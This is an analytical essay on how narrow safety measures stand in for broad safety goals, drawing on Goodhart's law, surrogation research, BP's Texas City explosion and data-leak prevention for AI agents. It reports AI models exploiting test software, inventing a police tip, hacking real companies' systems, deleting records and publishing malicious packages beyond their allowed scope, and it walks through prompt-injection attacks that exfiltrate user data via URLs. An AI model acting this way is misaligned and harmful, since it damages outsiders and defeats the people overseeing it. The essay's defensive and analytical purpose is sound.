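# When a narrow measure replaces a safety goal: data-leak prevention and other proxies in industry and AI

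## How a measure comes to stand in for safety

Organisations that run refineries, build cars or release software tend to state broad safety goals, such as that nobody should get hurt at work or that the product should not harm its users. Nobody can measure such broad goals directly, so managers and regulators choose a proxy they can count, such as injuries per hours worked, scores in a crash test or attacks that a filter blocks. Large organisations need proxies, and good proxies have saved many lives. Proxy substitution begins when an organisation narrows its safety goal to a proxy, and it is complete when the organisation reports success on the proxy as success on the goal.

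The pattern is much older than AI, but AI products create new opportunities for it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing, sending email or changing files. Its maker can count the confidential records it leaks far more easily than everything else it might do wrong. Data-leak prevention, the controls that keep such records from getting out, is therefore an obvious candidate to stand in for the safety of the whole product. Most of the theory that explains how this happens comes from a monetary economist, a social psychologist, an anthropologist and a group of accounting researchers, none of whom were writing about AI agents.

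### From goal to claim in four steps

An invented chain of garages shows how the steps follow one another.

1. The chain promises to keep its customers' cars safe, without spelling out what that involves.
2. Management defines success as the average rating that customers give after a repair.
3. Bonuses, promotions and training time go to whatever raises the rating.
4. The chain advertises the safest repairs in town and cites its 4.9 stars.

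Only the advertisement misleads anybody, but the earlier steps make it easy to write. Real firms go at least as far as paying the bonuses. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) describes how customer ratings shape pay, hiring and strategy, although customers can rate only what they notice right away. They find out much later whether the mechanic fixed the brakes correctly. So even if everyone is honest, a mechanic who spends ten spare minutes chatting at the counter will do better under the scheme than a colleague who spends them rechecking a brake line. The ratings are still useful for detecting rudeness, delays and cars that break down on the way home.

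Managers often settle on such a measure because the data are already there. But as Manheim (2023) writes in *Building less-flawed metrics*, "easy to measure is rarely the same as important". He adds a less familiar difficulty, that the goal may be incoherent before anyone tries to measure it. A committee whose members want different things can agree on a number more easily than on what the number is for. For example, a company's lawyers, security engineers and customers can all endorse safety as a goal while worrying about different events.

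The English health service is a well-documented case of this narrowing. From 2001, the Department of Health published a star rating for each health care organisation, which combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single score, and managers with poor scores risked dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the assumption behind such targets as synecdoche, "taking a part to stand for a whole". Some parts of a hospital's work have good measures, some have poor ones and some have no usable data, so government by targets works only if the unmeasured parts do not matter. Safety claims depend in the same way on coverage, which is the share of the harms named in the safety goal that the proxy can detect. Even a long list of indicators can have low coverage if they all measure the part of the work where data are plentiful.

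### Honest scoping and fraud

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts to trick its agent into handing over confidential files, and the controls stop 950 of them. The developer could publish that result and add that it did not test whether the agent deletes things it should keep. This is honest scoping, because the developer states the limit alongside the figure. If the developer instead uses the same accurate figure to announce that its agent is 95% safer, that is proxy substitution. Reporting 950 when the controls stopped only 600 would be fraud.

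An auditor who recounts the attempts will catch the fraud but not the substitution, because the number in a substitution is correct. To expose a substitution, someone has to compare the number with the wording of the claim. The same is true of safetywashing, in which a developer presents gains in an AI model's general ability as progress in safety. Some cases are mixed, as when a company states the limit on page 40 of a technical document but leaves it out of the announcement that most customers read. It seems fair to judge such a company mainly by the announcement.

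Bevan and Hood point out that when a target is reported as met, there are four possible situations, which look alike from a distance. All may be well. The organisation may have met the target at the expense of work that nobody measures. It may have met the target in a way that defeated its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data. Their example of the third situation came from a voter who confronted Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and many local health bodies responded by refusing to book any appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Their figures could be accurate, but a patient who wanted to arrange a visit for the following week was worse off.

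Substituting a measure for a goal can also lead to fraud, as it did at the American bank Wells Fargo. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (Harris and Tayler, 2019) traces the affair to a confusion between the two. The bank wanted long-term relationships with customers and tracked them by "cross-selling", the number of products each customer held, aiming for eight. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Harris and Tayler argue that measurement itself was the real source of the trouble, because without a count of sales there could have been no quotas, pressure or bonuses. This seems to give measurement too much weight. They say themselves that almost every company has such a measurement system, yet very few end up with millions of fake accounts. The count made the fraud possible, but the pressure and the permissive sales culture, which Harris and Tayler also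 document, must explain much of it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's Law is the best-known statement of the general problem. In the 1970s central banks chose measures of the money supply as targets because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. Then the relationships broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart later recalled, in a text that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he therefore offered the law, as a humorous throwaway line, that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

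The social scientist Donald Campbell probably reached this idea before Goodhart. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) developed a talk he had given in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart was worried that economists would lose a relationship they relied on for inference, while Campbell was worried about how people would behave. The second half of Campbell's law matters more for safety, because on his account the work itself can get worse along with the measure.

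The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had already published a similar paraphrase. Strathern's wording is memorable but rather too strong. Goodhart said "tend to", and Campbell described a matter of degree. Many targets remain decent measures for years, and whether a particular one will fail depends on how it is connected to its goal.

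### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types by mechanism. In their basic model, a "regulator" (who could be a manager or an engineer) cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

*Regressional* failure can arise from noise alone. If M = G + error, selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky errors, so the winners will be worse than they look. If G and the error are normally distributed with variances a and b, and the error averages zero, then something that scores m points above average can be expected to be truly better than average by only m × a/(a + b) points. When a and b are equal, half of the lead is expected to be luck. A developer that trains twenty versions of a model and ships the one with the best safety score faces this problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call the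 effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, calls it the easiest to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the noise can discount the score. Both can be right, because the discount gives the developer an accurate expectation but does not improve the model.

In this mild case, the top scorer is still the best bet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) keeps the formula M = G + error but shows that the outcome can be worse if the errors are distributed differently. If the errors follow a power law, so that enormous ones are rare but not negligible, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M. Past some point, a higher score predicts a worse result on the goal. The risk therefore depends heavily on how large the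 measure's worst errors can be, which a firm will seldom learn from its average accuracy.

*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops doing so outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than the instrument can tolerate. In AI safety, a chatbot's maker might count refusals of dangerous requests. More refusals mean more safety up to a point, but a chatbot that refuses nearly everything will also turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate this breaking point in advance and should therefore accept a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. Their argument depends on the premise that badly behaved errors are the normal case under strong optimisation. They defend this premise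 as plausible but do not prove it, which makes it the part of the argument most open to challenge. It is harder to dispute their more modest point that a developer who has not yet passed the breaking point cannot tell from the proxy where it is.

*Causal* failure happens when someone changes a measure that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Builders put windmills in windy places, but adding windmills does not create wind, and enough of them will slow it. Similarly, a teacher who changes pupils' grades does not change what they know. In safety work, careful plant managers may both file many completed checklists and have few accidents. An order to file more checklists will then increase paperwork without reducing accidents, because the managers' care prevented the accidents. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example. If longer answers happen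 to be better because they are more informative, a model trained to grade answers may learn to reward length, and developers who train against that grader will get long answers that are no better.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. A more ordinary example is a contractor who tidies the site the day before a scheduled safety inspection. The 2022 study of reward models set this kind of failure aside because its models were too weak to scheme against their graders. That no longer holds for the strongest models, so the second party can now be the model being tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the testing and safety of language models, cites cases from the evaluator METR in which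 frontier models exploited the testing software or the visible test cases without doing the intended task.

Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against inferring the mechanism from the symptoms. Any of the four mechanisms could make a safety score rise while harm stays level, so naming one requires evidence specific to it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, keeping the inspection date secret, a tactic Manheim recommends, will hinder the contractor but won't help the developer who picked the luckiest of twenty models.

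### Surrogation

People who know that a measure is imperfect may still treat it as the goal. The accounting paper *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term "surrogation" for managers' tendency to act as though a measure were the thing it represents. In two experiments, managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim showed more surrogation than managers whose pay depended on several measures of the same aim. The likely reason is that when several measures do not quite agree, people remember that none of them is the aim itself.

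This research builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick on how people swap a hard question for an easier one. As Harris and Tayler summarise it, the swap needs an abstract objective, a concrete and conspicuous measure, and a person who accepts the exchange, perhaps without noticing. Safety meets the first condition because it is a very abstract objective.

Some experiments on surrogation don't rule out ordinary self-interest as an explanation. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to run a city's water treatment plant and choose among nine cheaper ways of treating the water. All nine kept water quality within the acceptable range, but larger savings came with lower quality. Half of the participants received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. On the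 scale of nine options, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the group with a share in the savings averaged 6.98. Akinyele interprets the gap as surrogation, but self-interest could explain it just as well, since someone who earns more by cutting costs may cut them while fully aware of the effect on the water. Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2018), in *Performance pay and multitasking in mission-oriented jobs*, found this kind of shift in effort in the laboratory, where performance pay raised output on the rewarded part of a job and lowered it on the unrewarded part, though it changed little when the job had a mission attached.

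*Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even when no compensation depended on it. Self-interest, at least in its simple form, cannot explain that. The study also found support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. Consistent with this, the brain scans in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2024) linked greater brain activity and longer response times to less surrogation, although this association does not establish which causes which.

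An executive who announces that a product is safe on the strength of one good figure may sincerely believe it and have no bonus at stake. Discussion alone does not seem to correct this mistake. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that managers who had chosen a strategy themselves were less prone to treat the measure as if it were the strategy (surrogation), while managers who had only deliberated about the strategy were not. These experiments concerned business strategy, so their effect sizes can't be applied to a safety department. But they suggest that a firm does little to prevent surrogation if it gives its engineers a finished safety metric and then holds a meeting about the metric's purpose.

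### What a good figure can hide

A safety proxy can improve while total harm increases. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI agent causes 100 units of expected harm a year (the probability of each bad event multiplied by its severity): 20 from leaks of confidential data, 50 from destructive actions such as deleting files, and 30 from bad advice. The firm installs controls that cut harm from leaks by 95%, to 1 unit. Encouraged by this result, it gives the agent access to more systems, and harm from destructive actions rises by half, to 75 units. If harm from bad advice stays the same, the total rises to 106 units.

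| Source of harm | At the start | After the leak controls | After wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Destructive actions | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Bad advice | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 106 |
| Reduction in leak harm | – | 95% | 95% |

The leak controls lower total harm by 19%, because leaks cause 20% of the harm and the controls reduce that portion by 95%. Perfect controls would have lowered the total by 20%. The reduction is worth paying for, and if leaks had made up 80 of the 100 units of harm, the same controls would have removed 76% of the total. But a firm that measures only leaks cannot tell whether they cause 20% or 80% of the harm.

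Wider access then turns the gain into a loss. Total harm reaches 106, which is worse than before the firm did anything, yet the firm can still truthfully report a 95% reduction in leak harm. The example is generous because it assumes that an agent with more access leaks no more than before. The firm's reasoning is plausible. Bevan and Hood describe how the British government offered "earned autonomy", meaning lighter inspection and oversight, to public bodies that scored well on their targets. An agent given more freedom because of its leak figure can do more in the areas that the figure doesn't measure. Even a rise of less than half in those areas can cancel the gain. If harm from destructive actions goes up by 38%, from 50 units to 69, it offsets the entire reduction in leak harm.

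## Data-leak prevention as a measure of AI agent safety

An AI agent that can read a user's email can also send what it reads to a stranger, and the user may never find out. OpenAI has published several accounts of how it tries to prevent this. They are precise enough to show what one form of data-leak prevention (DLP) covers, and therefore how much of an agent's safety a measure of leaks could capture.

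### How a web address can carry private data

When a browser requests a web page, it sends the site the page's full address, which sites commonly log. The address can contain other information. If someone searches a shop's website for red shoes, the words "red shoes" will often appear at the end of the address, where the shop's computers read them. The same part of the address could also contain private data, such as the shopper's bank balance.

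OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can make an agent leak its user's data through a URL. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page, email or document to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Suppose a user wants a summary of an article, and the article contains an instruction to load a picture from a URL that ends with the user's email address. If the agent obeys, it fills in the email address and requests the picture. The attacker runs the site that hosts the picture, and finds the email address in the site's log. The agent may still write a good summary, and because software often loads pictures and link previews in the background, the user has no reason to suspect anything.

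### OpenAI's link check

In January 2026, OpenAI described a defence against data leaks that checks the exact web address and ignores the site's reputation. OpenAI had decided that a list of trusted websites would not be enough, partly because well-known sites often forward visitors to other sites, and partly because a strict list would raise so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them.

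1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web much as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the index contains the address, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If the index does not contain it, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user and waits for a decision.

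The check works because the crawler has no access to the user's private data. It is therefore unlikely to have recorded a URL containing text from the user's inbox, whereas a URL that an agent has just built from private data will normally be new. OpenAI says a public URL is "much less likely" to contain private data, but does not rule it out.

OpenAI claims one guarantee for the check, which is that it stops an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" while loading something from the web (a URL is a web address). It then names four things that the check does not automatically guarantee:

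- that the content of a web page is trustworthy;
- that a site won't try to manipulate the user;
- that a page won't contain misleading or harmful instructions;
- that browsing is safe "in every possible sense".

The check is designed to detect addresses that might carry private data, so it looks for addresses the crawler has not seen before. When it works as intended, a public page that recommends eating a poisonous mushroom will still load without a warning, and a private link to a colleague's holiday photos may trigger one.

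OpenAI's engineering post is honest about the scope of the check. It lists the limits directly below the guarantee and describes the check as one layer of a broader defence that includes training the model to resist manipulation. The warning shown to users is less precise. Its title is "Check this link is safe", although the text beneath explains the actual concern, that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. A user who hasn't read the post could reasonably infer that links which open without a warning have passed a safety check. "This link may share your data" would have been just as short and more accurate. If companies should answer mainly for what their customers read, the title matters more than the post. Still, the lapse is small, because OpenAI is asking users to check the link, not assuring them that it is safe.

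### Limiting the damage of manipulation

Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argued more generally for this kind of defence. Early prompt injections were often blunt commands, which newer models have learned to resist. Attackers have responded with messages that resemble confidence tricks. In a 2025 example that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, an email disguised as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring stated that the assistant had full authority to process an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

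Some security products try to sort incoming text into malicious and harmless. OpenAI argues that these products usually miss attacks as sophisticated as this one, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It concludes that designers should expect some manipulation to succeed and should limit what it can achieve. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to that worker, so a sensible company caps refunds as well as training its staff.

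The argument is persuasive, but the comparison is broader than the defences OpenAI describes. A cap on refunds limits the company's loss whether the customer lied or the worker made a mistake. The main defence in the post is Safe Url, OpenAI's name for the link check. When the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission. A related control monitors small applications built inside ChatGPT for unexpected communications. OpenAI says it aims to prevent silent "potentially dangerous actions" as well as silent transmissions of sensitive information, but both defences deal with transmissions.

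OpenAI says that the attacks it sees on ChatGPT most often try to extract secrets from a conversation, and that most of the ones it knows of fail because the model refuses. This gives OpenAI a reason to emphasize preventing leaks, and a company should defend against the attacks it observes. But an agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it, and this evidence doesn't cover those cases.

OpenAI also offers a blunter defence, which is to switch features off. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February as an optional setting for business, education and health-care plans, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also disables Agent Mode, file downloads and Deep Research, a feature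 that investigates a question across many sources. These restrictions do not depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker cannot remove them by persuading the model. OpenAI recommends the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and calls it "not necessary for most users".

OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, also lists its limits. A planted instruction can still reach ChatGPT through a stored page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. Data could still leak, for example through connected apps that an administrator has left on. The setting does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

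Lockdown Mode probably also prevents much harm unrelated to leaks, because an assistant that cannot act on a website cannot damage anything there. In the 100-unit example, by contrast, a firm gave its agent more access because the leak figure was low. Two products with the same leak figure can therefore differ greatly in total harm, depending on whether the developer restricted what the agent could do or only filtered what it sent.

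The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for certain features that connect to the network. OpenAI says it will remove a label once security advances have sufficiently reduced the risks for general use, but doesn't say how it will measure this. If it used a measure of data leaks, removing the label would come close to proxy substitution.

### Why firms start with leaks

There is a sound engineering reason to tackle leaks first. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, traces this kind of data theft to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but an assistant needs private data to help with the user's email and exposure to untrusted content to read the open web. Willison argues that the ability to send data out is by far the easiest of the three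 to restrict without making the system much less useful. He praises Lockdown Mode for restricting it with fixed rules rather than another AI system, which a clever attacker might also subvert. He adds that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Willison's argument applies only to data theft. An attacker who wants files deleted doesn't need a way to get data out, only an agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files. An agent can also delete files by mistake, without any attacker. Although blocking the agent from sending data out is the easiest way to prevent data theft, it isn't necessarily the easiest way to make the agent safe.

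Legal duties also give banks a reason to focus on leaks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a survey by an industry body that publishes security guidance, lists regulations and standards that respondents must deal with, including the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard for protecting card data. Under rules like these, a leaked customer record is a recognised kind of event for which somebody at the bank is already responsible. Respondents also mentioned laws that address other risks, including DORA, an EU regulation on whether financial firms can withstand failures of their technology, and the EU AI Act. Legal duty therefore explains why a bank cannot ignore leaks, but not why it would give them priority over a failed service.

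Firms also already have tools for preventing data leaks. Security teams were monitoring email and file uploads for confidential records before their colleagues began using chatbots, and they can extend the same rules to chatbots. One respondent to the survey described a central gateway for AI tools that lets the organisation innovate "while maintaining strict data loss prevention standards". Security teams can get a budget to extend a working programme much more easily than to start a new one, such as a programme to prevent bad advice from AI.

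Finally, leaks look easy to count because software can log data as it crosses a boundary. Bad advice is harder to count because the person who follows it may discover the mistake months later or never. Even so, many firms cannot count their leaks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals, who selected generative AI tools more often than any other route through which data might leak. Only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to those tools.

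In the same survey, only 16% of respondents who had suffered data loss said DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. That figure probably makes the controls look worse than they are, since it leaves out organisations whose controls prevented all loss. The sponsor, Jazz Security, calls conventional DLP "broken" and sells an alternative, so it had an interest in a poor result for DLP. The reporting figure is more informative because it concerns what firms can see, whether or not they have lost data.

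### Blocked leaks and successful leaks

A firm that cannot see every leak can still count the ones it blocks, and a high count looks impressive in a presentation. But the count may rise simply because people use the tool more. It equals the number of requests people send, multiplied by the share that contain confidential data and the share of those that the controls catch. Only the last factor measures the quality of the controls.

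Suppose that employees send 10,000 requests a month to an AI tool, that 1% of the requests contain confidential data, and that the firm's controls catch 60% of those. The firm blocks 60 leaks and misses 40. A year later, use has tripled and the controls catch only half of the leaks, so the firm blocks 150 and misses 150. It can truthfully report that it blocks two and a half times as many leaks as before, although nearly four times as many succeed.

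The count can also fall when safety improves. If the firm trains its employees well, they will paste fewer confidential records into the tool and fewer leaks will be blocked, making it harder for a manager to meet a target for blocked leaks. False alarms can inflate the count, because an over-sensitive filter also stops harmless messages. The most important figure is the number of missed leaks, which the controls did not record.

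### What security professionals fear most

In the Cloud Security Alliance's financial-services survey, people who manage AI risk seemed far more concerned about leaks than about any other risk. When asked to choose the three greatest security risks when using AI, 61% of respondents included the leakage of sensitive data through prompts, files, chat history or other means. Excessive permissions for AI agents and tools came next at 33%. Only 19% chose prompt injection or jailbreaks that cause harmful actions, and 3% chose theft of the model itself.

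The Alliance summarizes this as "61% cite data leakage as top AI risk", under a heading that describes AI risk as primarily a data problem. Respondents had three choices each, so the figure does not show how many would have put leakage first. The report's percentages for separate risks add up to 281. By a rough count, the four risks that involve exposure of data or credentials account for 130 of these points, or 46%, while excessive permissions, prompt injection and tampering with an agent's tools account for 61, or 22%. These categories overlap, since an agent with too many permissions may also leak data. Exposure is still clearly the leading concern, but "primarily" overstates its share.

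Success at preventing one kind of leak is little evidence of success at preventing others. The Alliance emphasizes leaks from ordinary use more than leaks from attacks. It gives the example of employees who did not know their company's policy and put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them. Their security team noticed quickly, but OpenAI's link check would not have helped, because the employees disclosed the records themselves before any agent opened a link.

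The survey was narrower than some descriptions suggest. Its 340 respondents were individual professionals, not institutions. According to Anjuna, the security company that sponsored the survey, they worked in areas such as cloud computing, AI, cybersecurity and compliance, and the Alliance recruited them through its membership network, partner organisations and industry events. Because the question was about security risks, it is unsurprising that the answers do not include harm to customers from bad financial advice. Respondents answered between January and March 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real companies' systems.

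Anjuna commissioned the report, as the Cloud Security Alliance discloses. Anjuna sells technology that protects data while computers are processing it, and the report recommends this type of technology in more than one place. Anjuna also sells controls over what agents do, so its commercial interest is not limited to leaks. Thales (2026), which sells data-protection products, surveyed 237 IT and security professionals for its own report on the financial sector and named the exposure of sensitive data among the significant risks that AI has introduced, alongside rapid change and trust in outside suppliers. The 61% figure may still be accurate, but companies that sell data protection are likely to fund questions about data, and over time those questions influence what everyone else thinks the problem is.

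One vendor's use of the survey shows how safety can be narrowed to data-leak prevention. Cognetryx, which sells private AI systems to regulated institutions, describes the respondents as "340 financial institutions" and sums up the main risk as "Not the model misbehaving. The data leaving." It then offers a system that keeps the customer's data inside the customer's own environment. This summary is narrower than the survey, in which a third of respondents were worried about agents with too many permissions. However, Cognetryx claims only that its system removes data leakage, not that keeping data in that environment makes an AI product safe.

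OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its technical posts. The evidence therefore shows skewed priorities more than it proves that data protection has replaced overall safety as the goal. Proving that would require an example of a company or government offering data protection as proof that an AI product was safe overall. Customers may still make that inference themselves. A bank's directors who hear that the main risk of AI is data leaving the bank, and then hear that their data will not leave, can wrongly conclude that the product is safe.

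### Harm without a leak of the user's data

A small incident from July 2026 shows what a leak measure misses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form, and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes it as writing "I may have information regarding this case". The model had invented the tip. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October, and then found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

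Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions barred it from entering personal data, logging in, opening accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A made-up tip need not break the rule on personal data, so a count of data leaks would have shown no failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other unintended actions and says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of the outcome, though the spam filter was partly responsible for it.

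Other test incidents did more damage. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security exercises in which a model had to break into a mock network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained login credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's live data, which Anthropic called the most serious impact it had found. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter further systems at a security company.

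A large part of this harm was the disclosure of outsiders' data. Controls that guard a user's own secrets would not have detected this, because Anthropic's own data did not leak. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so anyone who had rated the tests by what the models could leak would have rated them close to harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that an exercise with only fictional contents may appear low-risk, but concludes that advanced agents without access to sensitive information "nevertheless present a substantial threat on their own".

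Anthropic published its first account of the Opus 4.7 incident within a week of finding it, and that account covered what the model took. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records. In July it had attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, but it now also found recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and it had never tested models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic also notes that the models were running without the security safeguards of its released products, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

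Similar incidents occurred in a separate exercise, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. As before, the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were disabled.

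Agents can also bother outsiders while doing ordinary office work. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, where several AI agents with their own computers pursue open-ended goals. Over two weeks, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most contained factual errors or made-up claims. Each false email does little harm, but it wastes some of the recipient's time even if it leaks no confidential data.

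The table groups these events by type of harm and shows which ones a count of the user's leaked data would include. The lost-service example is hypothetical, and OpenAI mentions the wrong answer as a possibility on its Lockdown Mode page.

| Harm | Example | Registered by a leak measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | An agent puts its user's email address into a web address | Yes |
| Altered or deleted data | Claude Opus 4.7 deletes a real company's records during a test | No |
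| Lost service | An agent changes a setting and takes a shop's website offline | No |
| Harm to the user | An instruction in an uploaded file causes ChatGPT to give a wrong answer | No |
| Harm to outsiders | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip; 15 systems run Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | No |

A broader measure could cover some of what is missing from the first row by counting, for example, any confidential data that an agent obtains without permission, whoever owns it. It would have included the credentials and records that the Claude models took from outside companies, but not the deletion or the false tip.

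The share of harm that a leak measure covers depends on what the agent can do and whom it can affect, so one row in five does not mean a fifth of the harm. If a bank's assistant can only answer employees' questions from the bank's own files, disclosure may well be the largest risk, and a good leak figure would be informative about the assistant's overall safety. The same figure would be much less informative for an agent that can fill in forms on any website.

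## Worker injury rates before the Texas City and Deepwater Horizon explosions

Long before anyone built an AI agent, oil companies judged safety mainly by how often workers got hurt. Injury rates are well worth tracking, but they cover only part of safety and are of very little use in predicting whether a refinery is about to explode.

### Personal safety and process safety

Personal safety concerns slips, falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and pressures contained to prevent leaks, fires and explosions. A process safety failure can kill many people at once, including people outside the plant.

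Falls and other common worker injuries largely have different causes from major explosions. Handrails and seat belts prevent injuries but do nothing about a corroded pipe or a broken gauge. Explosions are also much rarer. Suppose that neglected maintenance doubles a refinery's chance of a major explosion from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 25. The refinery will still get through 96 years in 100 without one, and its injury figures in those years may look just as they did before. If managers also run a successful campaign against falls, the injury rate will improve while the risk of an explosion doubles.

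### What BP measured and rewarded at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed what happened in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty instrument showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that opened straight into the air. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were contractors working in or around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the equipment. According to Insurance Journal (2012), contract workers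 had just returned to the trailers from a lunch held to praise their excellent injury record.

BP had earned some of that praise. After the Texas City explosion, it set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel found that BP had significantly improved personal safety in recent years. In July 2004, Texas City's managers told the visiting head of BP's refining business that their injury rate was the "best ever".

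BP's stated goal was no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment, but its bonus plan at Texas City gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003–04 the plan's only safety measure was the injury rate. Managers' personal contracts also covered deaths, days off work and vehicle accidents, but not process safety. A small process-safety group at the refinery tracked equipment inspections, tests of relief valves and the completion of follow-up tasks, though by 2004 none of these figures affected anyone's pay.

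BP's bonus formula included the completion of process-safety tasks until 2003. The completion rate at the Texas City refinery fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked the drop to the change in the formula. Over the same two years, the number of times material escaped from pipes or vessels rose from 399 to 607 a year. Both trends were in BP's records while its managers were celebrating the injury rate.

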